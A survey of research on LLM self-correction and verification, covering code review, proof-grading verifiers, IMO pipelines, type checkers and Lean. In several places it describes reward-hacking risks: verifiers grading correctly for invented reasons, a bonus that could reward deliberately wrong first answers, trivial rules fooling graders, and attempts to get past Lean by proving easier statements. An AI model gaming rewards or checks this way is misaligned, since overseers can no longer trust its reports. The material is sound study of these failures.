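Asking a model to explain and fix faults can lead it to find faults in correct work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met written requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The models rejected more correct programs under the fullest prompt, which also asked them to explain any "no" and supply corrected code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) had attributed this effect to the demand for a fix biasing models towards assuming a defect.

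In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six newer models and audited the programs. One of the three benchmarks had never run its own tests, so any program that loaded had passed. After the first audit, Farrag found defects in 79 more programs. The table shows the share of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected. The last two rows also include Java programs.

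| Study and labels | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Replication, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Replication, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Replication, labels corrected again | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Many of the rejections counted as false had been correct. The fuller prompt still had an effect, but a much smaller one. It added 5.4 points on the audited labels (95% interval 4.0 to 6.7) and 2.2 points on the final labels.

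Some of the proposed fixes would have broken working code. Of 406 fixes to programs labelled correct in the audit, 17.5% failed the tests or did not run. Excluding programs later found to be defective leaves only 121 fixes, of which 28.9% failed or did not run. For programs with planted bugs, 93.1% of the fixes passed.

To apply the accuracy rule roughly to these figures, suppose 10 of 100 programs are buggy and a developer accepts every fix. The reviewer repairs about 9.2 of the buggy programs, wrongly rejects about 5.3 correct ones, and breaks about 1.5 of those. Revision clearly helps here, despite the biased prompt, because the reviewers repair nearly all the bugs. Short programs with planted bugs are probably an easy case, though.

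### How much depends on the wording

A one-sentence instruction can make a model much more likely to accept the same false claim. Chen and colleagues took problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and put a false claim in its stored memory. The model adopted the claim in 3.3% of cases, but in 70% when the prompt told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it.

Wording can also protect correct work. Mao and colleagues added a rule that agents must present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. It fell to 10.8% with a program that blocked irreversible commands when the agent seemed to be giving in to an accusation. Every accusation in the benchmark is false, so these results don't show how many necessary repairs the two measures would prevent.

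Farrag compared the effects of wording and evidence more directly. Showing reviewers what the program did on the examples in its requirement reduced false rejections by 1.5 points on the audited labels, while asking for an explanation and fix increased them by 5.4 points. But a few examples are weak evidence that a program is correct, and whether the program was correct affected the reviewers' decisions far more than either change. With the same fuller prompt and the final labels, they rejected about 99% of buggy programs and 6% of correct ones.

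Wording therefore seems to matter in two ways. It can determine whether a model checks an answer at all, as "Wait" does for 1 + 1 = 3. It also matters more when the model can't find the relevant facts. A model that checks a short program can find them, and they largely determine the outcome. In CAVE-Bench it can't, so the decision depends much more on how someone makes the accusation and on the agent's rules for responding to it.

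Even a true complaint can cause damage if it doesn't identify the fault. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents whose work had failed a check learned only that it had failed. They repaired a third to a half of the failures, but the rate at which they broke working features rose by 3 to 9 points.

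## Training a model to find faults in its own proofs

When a model is told only that its answer failed, it has to find the fault itself, and most models do this badly. Developers can train this skill, using known answers or expert grades as outside evidence. The finished model then revises its work with no external signal. The best results are in mathematics, where models trained this way have reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school contest that requires full proofs.

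### SCoRe and the second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early success with SCoRe, a method tested on Google's Gemini models. The model answers a question, reads a fixed instruction that there might be an error, and answers again. During training, a program compares both answers with the correct one, but the model gets no such help at test time.

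In one example, *n* leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the model has to find the remainder of (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6). Its first attempt correctly reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gave the remainder of 192 as 1. Its second attempt replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, which gave 24 and the right remainder, 3.

Simpler training did not work. Kumar and colleagues trained a model on pairs of wrong and corrected answers, and its second attempts scored only 1.8 points higher than its first. When they added examples of right answers left alone, the model changed no test answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Models trained on stored examples also learned to fix the old model's mistakes better than their own new ones.

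Ordinary reinforcement learning had a related problem. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by correcting its first answer or by giving its best answer at once and then repeating it. The model learned to repeat its first answer, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse.

SCoRe prevents it in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can then improve its reward only by making better corrections. In the second stage both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of

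*α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is positive for a repair, negative for damage and zero otherwise.

The bonus could teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. If the rewards are simply added and *α* is above 1, correcting a wrong first answer earns 1 + *α*, more than the 2 earned by two right answers. This does not seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

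The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| None, prompted with Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Pairs of wrong and corrected answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
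| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The model's repair rate rose by about half, while its damage rate fell to less than a tenth of the original. Its final score was only 2.6 points above the first-attempt score of the model trained on single answers, which needed half as many answers. SCoRe did better when compared with voting. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among independent answers added 7.4 points, while revising 16 answers once each added 10.5.

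### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs

SCoRe's reward requires an answer that a program can check. A proof may have no final answer, and a flawed argument may still reach a correct one. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to judge the argument itself.

Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them. It could improve a proof once the verifier had pointed out the problems, so it lacked the ability to criticise its proofs, not to revise them. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this ability to criticise in several steps.

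1. Experts graded proofs. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians gave a sample of these proofs 1 for a complete argument, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
2. A verifier learned the grades. It read a problem and a proof, listed any faults and gave a grade *s*′. If the expert's grade was *s*, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.
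3. A meta-verifier learned to check the list of faults. Without it, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for an invented reason. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned from them to judge whether the faults were real and justified the grade. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by this judgement.
4. A generator learned to write a proof and then an honest assessment of it, with the verifier supplying the grades.
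5. The generator's new proofs became training material for the verifier. The system analysed each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported faults. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

The meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. However, the meta-verifier itself measured that quality.

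In step 4, let *s* be the verifier's grade for the proof, *s*′ the grade the generator gives itself, and *m* the score for its written self-assessment, between 0 and 1. If the reply has the required format, the generator's reward is

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24*m*(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)

The first term rewards a good proof, and the second rewards an accurate assessment of it. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case when *m* = 1.

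| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that reports a fatal flaw in its proof receives a reward of 0.24 instead of 0. The reward is much higher if it repairs the flaw before replying, so the best strategy is to look for faults and fix as many as possible.

### From eight attempts to a large search

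Shao and colleagues first tested plain revision rounds on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO. The model wrote a proof and assessed it, then used both to write a new version. It stopped when it gave itself a perfect grade or had made eight attempts. The average grade of the final proofs rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. When the model used its own grades to choose the best proof from 32 runs, that proof scored well above the average.

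DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs in this test, and the generator had been trained to get high grades from that verifier. The test therefore shows that the generator and the verifier agree on which proofs are better, but not how many were correct.

The evidence for the larger search is stronger because mathematicians graded its results. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. The search then selected the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and paired each with eight analyses, favouring those that reported faults. The model wrote one new proof from each proof-analysis pair, producing 512 per iteration. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 iterations.

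This design also limits the damage from a bad rewrite. The rewrite joins a pool of candidates without replacing the proof it came from, so it does harm only if the verifier ranks it too highly.

The search solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in North America, it scored 118 of 120 points, compared with a best human score of 90. One model wrote and checked all the proofs in these runs. These results are the strongest case for revision without an external signal, and they are hard to explain as an artefact of grading.

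It doesn't show that revising proofs was better than writing more from scratch. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison, using a similar system built from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The system was tested on 30 hard problems, and three models from other companies scored each proof out of 7. A version trained by reinforcement learning wrote 128 proofs per problem, and the proofs its verifier accepted scored 47 points in total. After one round of 128 rewrites, the total was 82. In a separate test, writing another 128 proofs from scratch raised the total only from 87 to 92.

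The comparison is inexact because the second test had a laxer rule for accepting proofs and so started from a higher score. Still, the difference is large, and it is in the opposite direction from Verma's result for small programs, where blind resampling did better. A critique that identifies a specific bad step in a long proof provides more useful information for the next attempt than the output of a failed test provides to a small model.

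Moshkov and colleagues also dropped the reward for honest self-assessment, setting its weight to 0 and the other weight to 1. Their system scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal threshold. A generator may not need to judge its own work well if a separate panel of verifiers does so.

### The same loop without special training

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used ordinary models and changed only the prompts. Their pipeline has six steps:

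1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves that solution.
3. A verifier prompt asks for a list of faults, divided into critical errors and gaps in justification.
4. An optional review deletes faults that aren't real, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does.
5. The model revises the solution and returns it to the verifier.
6. The program accepts the solution if it passes the verifier five times, or rejects it if serious faults remain.

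The verifier prompt tells the model not to repair any faults it finds. If the model finds a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on that error. If it finds a gap, it assumes the disputed claim is true and checks the rest of the proof.

The pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems when run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The evaluation project MathArena had scored the same models at 21 to 38% when each wrote 32 solutions and chose its best. The two tests used different amounts of computation, because Huang and Yang ran the whole pipeline an unstated number of times per problem. Gemini also used nearly all of its 32,768 reasoning tokens in the first step, so part of the gain probably came from having more tokens for reasoning.

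MathArena later ran its own test of the pipeline on a 2025 contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% alone, but in *RefineBench* the same model barely improved by criticising itself. A proof can be checked line by line for invalid steps, whereas a checklist may contain requirements that the model has no way to guess. Huang and Yang's prompts are also far stricter than a general request for improvement.

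Google's research agent Aletheia combines revision with starting again. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a verifier that sorts each candidate solution into one of three groups. Correct solutions become the output, those that need minor fixes go to a reviser, and critically flawed ones go back to the generator, which starts again. Restarting should reduce anchoring when the whole approach is wrong. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) reports the agent's work on research problems.

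### Verifiers that start with a fresh context

Rethlas, another research agent, uses separate agents to write and check proofs. In the experiments reported in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026), both normally ran on the same model, GPT-5.4. The writer keeps its notes from one round to the next, including examples and failed approaches. The verifier starts with a fresh context for every submission and is given only the proof and its references.

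In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) compares this to the separation between an author and a referee. Authors tend to believe their own proofs, and a verifier that reads the reasoning behind a proof may be persuaded by it, but the writer needs that history to avoid repeating old mistakes. Rethlas accepts a proof only when the verifier reports no errors and no gaps.

GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web interface, produced a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups that had no published answer. Rethlas, using GPT-5.5, found a correct proof in 44 minutes. On a harder problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, the verifier rejected the drafts from all three runs, which left the problem unsolved but was better than approving a bad proof.

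These cases compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the fresh context, which had mixed results in the earlier experiments with essays and planted errors. Rethlas's verifier also has outside evidence in the form of published theorems, which it finds with a search engine and uses to check citations. The proof about algebraic groups still cited a survey for a claim that the survey's theorem does not contain. The right source was a copyrighted book, which Rethlas had avoided because its rules required it to quote every cited theorem in full.

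### When author and verifier share an error

In DeepSeekMath-V2, if the generator and the verifier miss the same mistake, the generator receives the full reward of 1.00 for a wrong proof and a wrong assessment of it.

Repeated checking solves only part of this problem. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of missing a certain flaw each time it reads a proof. If the misses are independent, all 64 analyses will miss it in only about one in 850 cases. But if the verifier hasn't learned that a theorem requires an extra condition, it may miss the flaw every time, in which case 64 analyses are no better than one.

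Moshkov and colleagues tested several panels of verifiers on 300 proofs. They counted a proof as correct if their jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it full marks. The set contained many difficult proofs that had scored well, so the figures are useful for comparing panels but not for estimating error rates in general.

| Panel and number of passes required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
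|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Model trained on examples, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained models, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained models, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The system used the strictest two-model panel, although it rejected four in five correct proofs. A wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool and can still be accepted later, whereas a wrongly accepted one ends the search. The two trained models also made partly different mistakes. The model trained on examples accepted eight wrong proofs when used alone, and the other trained model rejected six of them.

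Some errors got past every version. Of the 25 proofs the strict panel accepted, the jury gave 23 full marks and took one point off another for a small formality. It gave the last proof 0 because it relied on a false symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample disproved its result. All three versions of the model, judging it eight times each, had given that proof a perfect grade.

Using models from different companies doesn't fully remove the problem. At IMO 2026, the system's own verifier and the outside jury both scored its proofs at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". The stricter test for acceptance agreed better with the official grades. The panel accepted neither of those two proofs, and the four it did accept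 received full marks.

A verifier can also learn to reward superficial features of a proof. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) reports that a trivial rule graded one large set of proofs with 65% accuracy, better than GPT-4.1. The rule accepted a proof only if the problem did not mention a triangle and the text contained three hyphens in a row. Models often fail at geometry, and the strongest models in that set often separated sections with hyphens.

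Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge proofs. On recent contest proofs graded by people, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were right from 23% to 54%. But on problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which was within the noise. They suspect the model learned to notice missing justifications more than false mathematics. A strict prompt with no training did about as well on the contest proofs, at 58%.

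The expert labels have errors too. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human graders of their training set were right about 90% of the time. A verifier trained on such labels may learn some of the graders' mistakes, and we can't tell from the same labels whether it has become better than the graders.

### How often experts find errors

Models' proofs have done much worse in expert checks on research problems than on contest problems. Aletheia tried 700 open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and its verifier marked 212 of the answers as potentially correct. According to a Lean community (2026) discussion, human graders found 63 answers technically correct and 137, more than two thirds of those graded, fundamentally flawed. Liu credits Aletheia with solving only four of the open problems by itself. A technically correct answer may repeat a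 known result or settle an uninteresting interpretation of the question.

A verifier could produce figures like these even if it judged research proofs as well as contest proofs. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the proofs it sees are correct, about 89% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 5% are correct, as may happen with open problems, about 30% of those it accepts will be. An open problem may also ask for a proof of something false, whereas contest problems always have a solution.

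Aletheia did better on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished lemmas from mathematicians' current work. A majority of assessors accepted six of its answers. One of its two answers to the seventh lemma contained a well-hidden fatal error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty proving this answer wrong because it had no counterexample and could hardly find one online.

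More careful checking finds more errors. Liu describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes faults and another decides whether each is real. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method caught with the open model gpt-oss-120b when the method could reject at most 5% of valid proofs.

| Method | Putnam problems | First Proof lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 38.4% | 35.9% |
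| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6% | 62.3% |

Training helped a lot on the contest problems but added only about four points on the research lemmas, where the system still missed more than a third of the invalid proofs. The model was deliberately weak.

Stronger models miss errors as well. Liu reports that OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints that OpenAI's internal review had passed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after correction. One of Rethlas's results answers a 2014 question in algebra. A second agent translated its proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so Ju and colleagues did not have to rely on a model's judgement of the proof.

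## Exact checkers for puzzles, typed programs and formal proofs

Lean checks a proof by applying fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds. Similar checkers exist for many puzzles and for the types in a computer program. Revising with such a checker resembles revising with oracle labels, since revision can stop as soon as an answer is right. But the checker applies the rules of the problem instead of using a stored answer, so it also works on new questions.

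### Four puzzles and a sound checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 four kinds of puzzle, with 100 instances of each. The puzzles were the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with unrelated words replacing the usual ones, such as "succumb" for one of the actions.

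All four are easy to check exactly. A program can evaluate the arithmetic, compare the colours at the two ends of every connection, or carry out a plan move by move.

Either GPT-4 or the checker judged each answer. If the judge rejected it, the next prompt included all the earlier answers and their feedback, for up to 15 rounds. The checker's feedback had three levels of detail: only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. The researchers also tried blind resampling, in which the checker accepted the first correct answer.

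| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Self-consistency, 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| Checker, blind resampling, 15 answers | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Checker, blind resampling, 25 answers | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Checker, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
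| Checker, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Checker, all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |

Self-critique failed on graph colouring mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its critiques often cited connections that did not exist. In Blocksworld, where self-critique helped, it rejected only 15% of correct plans. Newer models judge such answers much better, as the SAT results for Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. The self-critique row is therefore out of date, but the comparisons among the checker's rows are still useful.

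### How much the explanation adds

Self-consistency and blind resampling both draw 15 independent answers and differ only in how they choose among them: self-consistency takes a vote, and blind resampling uses the checker. Using the checker instead of a vote raised accuracy by 22 points on the Game of 24 and by 26 on both graph colouring and Blocksworld. The model never received any feedback, so all of that gain came from the checker's verdict.

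On three of the puzzles, naming the first error instead of just saying "wrong" changed the score by at most two points, which could easily be chance with 100 instances. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker.

The Blocksworld result is stronger than that conclusion implies. Naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% for 25 blind attempts. The same kind of message did not help in Mystery Blocksworld. An explanation helps only if the model can work out a repair from it, and GPT-4 could probably do that when a block was in the way, but not when an action "requires the pain object to be true".

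Extra guesses also help only up to a point. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance of solving each Game of 24 puzzle on each attempt, 15 attempts would solve 54% of them. The measured rate was 28%, which suggests that GPT-4 had almost no chance on many of the puzzles. An explanation could in principle help most on those puzzles, because the model rarely produces a right answer for the checker to accept.

### What a type checker does

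A type is a label for a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. A type checker reads a program without running it and checks whether every operation receives values of the kinds it accepts. Suppose a program adds the text "20" to the number 5. In a language where addition needs two numbers, the checker rejects this line and reports that it contains text where a number is required. A test would reveal the fault only if its input caused that line to run, whereas the type checker examines the line regardless of input.

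Suppose a shop's program stores a price of 20 dollars as 20 and a delivery charge of 50 cents as 50, then adds them to get 70. The checker accepts the sum because both values are whole numbers, but the customer owes 2,050 cents.

The programmer can expose this error by defining separate types, Dollars and Cents, and allowing addition only between values of the same type. The checker then rejects 20 Dollars plus 50 Cents with a message that names the two types. A model that receives this message can add a function that converts dollars to cents. But the types don't record how many cents make a dollar, so if the function multiplies by 10 instead of 100, the program passes the checker again and the customer pays 250 cents instead of 2,050.

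### Repair from type errors

Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, measured how much the detail in a type error message matters. They planted one error in each of 60 short programs and asked a model to repair them. In one program, a function used the operation for adding an item to a list instead of the one for joining two lists, which produced the message "Int vs. Listof(Int)".

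The programs had few type annotations, so the checker inferred most types from how the code used each value. A conflict can then appear far from the mistake that caused it. In 21 of the 60 programs, the checker reported the wrong line, in the worst case 44 lines from the mistake.

The researchers therefore compared four kinds of feedback. The most detailed listed every expression involved in the conflict, and the least detailed gave the results of failed tests instead of type errors. The table shows the share of successful repairs. The last column is for programs in which the researchers had replaced every name with a meaningless two-letter one.

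| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types, usually with no location | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Types and the place where they conflicted | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Types and all the expressions involved | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

Each extra detail helped the smaller model. Its successful repairs nearly always came on the first edit, so the detail seems to have improved its first guess about the fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little room for improvement until the names were removed. It then did worse when shown only a type conflict than when shown failed tests, so type errors are not always the better feedback.

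In 854 of the 872 cases where the smaller model removed the type error, the program also passed all its tests. This is weaker support for typed languages than it may seem, because each program had only one fault, and undoing it restored a working program. The study included no errors that a type checker accepts, such as adding dollars to cents. It also had no condition in which the model tried again without feedback.

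Type rules can also prevent errors while a model is writing code. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that stops a model from writing code that would break these rules. On two sets of small programming problems, this reduced the number of programs with compiler errors by 74.8% and 56.0%. Enforcing only the programming language's grammar would have reduced it by at most 9.0% and 4.8%, so most of the errors were not syntax errors.

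Repeated rounds of compiler feedback have diminishing returns. *RefactorAssist* (2026) tests a system that refactors programs, meaning it reorganises them without changing what they do. When a refactored program failed, the best version of the system received the edit, the compiler or runtime errors, and another model's explanation of the errors. It repaired 24.3% of the failures in the first round, 38.0% by the second and 70.8% within ten. The second round fixed about 18% of the failures that remained, and each later round fixed about 9% of those left on average, which is consistent with easier errors being fixed first.

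### Type errors and project rules in larger programs

In a large code base, a type checker may report errors that have nothing to do with the task. Pyrefly's *Talk*, from a 2026 Python conference, reports experiments by the developers of Pyrefly, a type checker. In code with thorough type annotations, type checking raised agents' success rate from about 80% to 84%. In poorly annotated code it made no meaningful difference, and agents often fixed type errors in neighbouring code instead of doing their task. The experiments on the two sets of code also used different models and type checkers, so the annotations may not fully explain the difference in results.

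The agents did best when they received the checker's results after every edit. When the checker ran only once, at the end of a task, they never went back to fix anything.

Some checkers enforce rules that a model could not infer from the code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Many broke a project's own conventions, such as a ban on printing to the screen from certain files. Agents either reviewed the changes without a checker or received a checker's findings, which gave each violation's location and the goal of its repair. Wynter counted a repair only if the code compiled and kept its new feature.

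| Model | Alone | With the checker's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Without the checker, the models repaired 14 or 15 of the 15 faults that were visible in the code. Of the 45 faults that broke rules about how a project's parts may depend on each other, they repaired between 5 and 19 alone and between 35 and 45 with the checker's findings. So most of the gain came from information the models had lacked. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the models given its findings were also allowed a second pass.

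### How Lean checks a proof

Lean extends type checking to mathematics. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so checking the proof means checking the value's type.

A model might be asked to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers *m* and *n* is even. Lean defines a number as even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*, so the assumptions supply an *a* with *m* = *a* + *a* and a *b* with *n* = *b* + *b*. The proof has to supply an *r* for the sum, and *a* + *b* works. Lean uses the rules of addition to check that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) equals (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*). If the model supplied *a* + *b* + 1 instead, Lean would reject the proof and report that the two sides did not match.

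A model usually writes short commands that tell Lean how to build the proof. Lean turns them into a complete proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. If the commands are nonsense, the kernel rejects the result and the model has to try again. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing formal proofs one of the best uses of language models. A writer can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry". Lean then accepts the file but warns that the proof is incomplete.

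A proof can also use theorems that others have proved. Lean's shared library contains more than 270,000 of them, according to Lean (2026). The method now works for very large proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### Retrying a failed Lean proof

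A Lean error message is precise and correct, so it should help a model revise a failed proof. Li and Li (2026) tested this in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, using hard problems from MiniF2F, a set of competition problems written in Lean. They tested two open models, the general-purpose Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning mode off and the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

The first experiment paired each problem with one failed proof and its error message, varied what the prompt contained, and drew four independent answers from each prompt. In the second, each model ran ten times on each of its 11 problems, with up to 64 attempts per run, and the prompt kept only the most recent failures. The table shows the share of problems solved in the first experiment and the share of runs solved in the second.

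| Shown to the model | Qwen, 4 answers | DeepSeek, 4 answers | Qwen, 64 attempts | DeepSeek, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only (blind resampling) | 26.9% | 24.8% | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Error message | 24.6% | 21.9% | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Failed proof | 10.8% | 10.2% | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proof and its error message | 24.0% | 8.8% | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 16.2% | 8.8% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
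| Failed proof of another theorem | 25.1% | 24.1% | – | – |

Both models solved far fewer problems when shown their own failed proof. Each answer started from the same prompt, so the fourth was no more of a fresh attempt than the first. Qwen copied the failed proof exactly in 16.6% of its answers and DeepSeek in 60.8%. When the prompt instead contained a failed proof of another theorem, these shares fell to 0.6% and 1.6%, and the models solved about as many problems as they did with no history. The presence of a bad proof therefore doesn't explain the drop by itself, but the study doesn't establish that copying caused it.

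The correct error message reversed most of this damage for Qwen. Qwen also did better with it than with a similar message from another problem, so the message's content mattered. Most of the benefit in the first experiment came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language. On those problems, adding the message raised the number solved from 8 to 25.

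DeepSeek gained nothing from the messages. Many reported that a name did not exist; the library had renamed it since the model's release. The model may not have known the new name, and the messages did not include it.

Neither model did reliably better with any kind of feedback than with blind resampling. Qwen did 18 points worse with feedback after 64 attempts, but the 95% interval runs from 42 points worse to 5 points better. DeepSeek did 51 points worse, and its whole interval was below zero.

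Counting attempts also favours revision, because revision prompts contain old proofs and are much longer. Qwen's revision prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. With a budget of 200,000 tokens per run, revision from failed proofs and their errors trailed blind resampling by 26 points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek. The comparison most favourable to revision counts only the tokens that the model writes. By that count, Qwen did about equally well with either method at 20,000 tokens, but DeepSeek still did much worse with revision.

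The result agrees with Verma's for small programs, but it may not hold for stronger systems. Li and Li cite another 2026 study, by Requena and colleagues, in which refinement was more efficient than repeated single attempts. The system in that study used leading models, managed what stayed in the prompt and searched the library, so it could look up a renamed theorem instead of guessing.

A model could also get past the checker by proving an easier theorem. To prevent this, the researchers' program discarded the model's version of the statement and attached the model's proof to the original. It also rejected any proof with a step marked "sorry". The researchers searched all 7,217 accepted proofs for ways of getting round the check, such as adding an axiom, and found none.

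### Counterexamples as feedback

A counterexample is an input that shows an answer is wrong. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses counterexamples to correct regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings of text and reject others. For example, a pattern for strings of seven or more letters should accept "abcdefg" but not "12abcdefg".

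Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote patterns for 30 descriptions. A program tested each pattern on 12 strings that the reference pattern accepts and 12 that it rejects. If the model's pattern failed, the program returned up to two strings that the model's pattern had wrongly rejected and up to two that it had wrongly accepted.

| Feedback | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 5 of 30 |
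| General request for self-correction | 8 of 30 |
| Number of failed strings only | 7 of 30 |
| Counterexamples | 27 of 30 |

The verdict alone was nearly useless here, though it helped on most of Stechly and colleagues' puzzles. One difference is that the model had four attempts here and 15 on the puzzles. Another is that a puzzle question states all the rules, while a short description of a pattern is often ambiguous.

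One description read "Contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral". The model's first successful pattern accepted any text with "dog" in it, which seems a fair reading. After more counterexamples, the model changed to a pattern that accepts only the word "dog" or a single character, so it rejects "hotdog". The counterexamples had supplied information about how to interpret "contains" to match the reference pattern.

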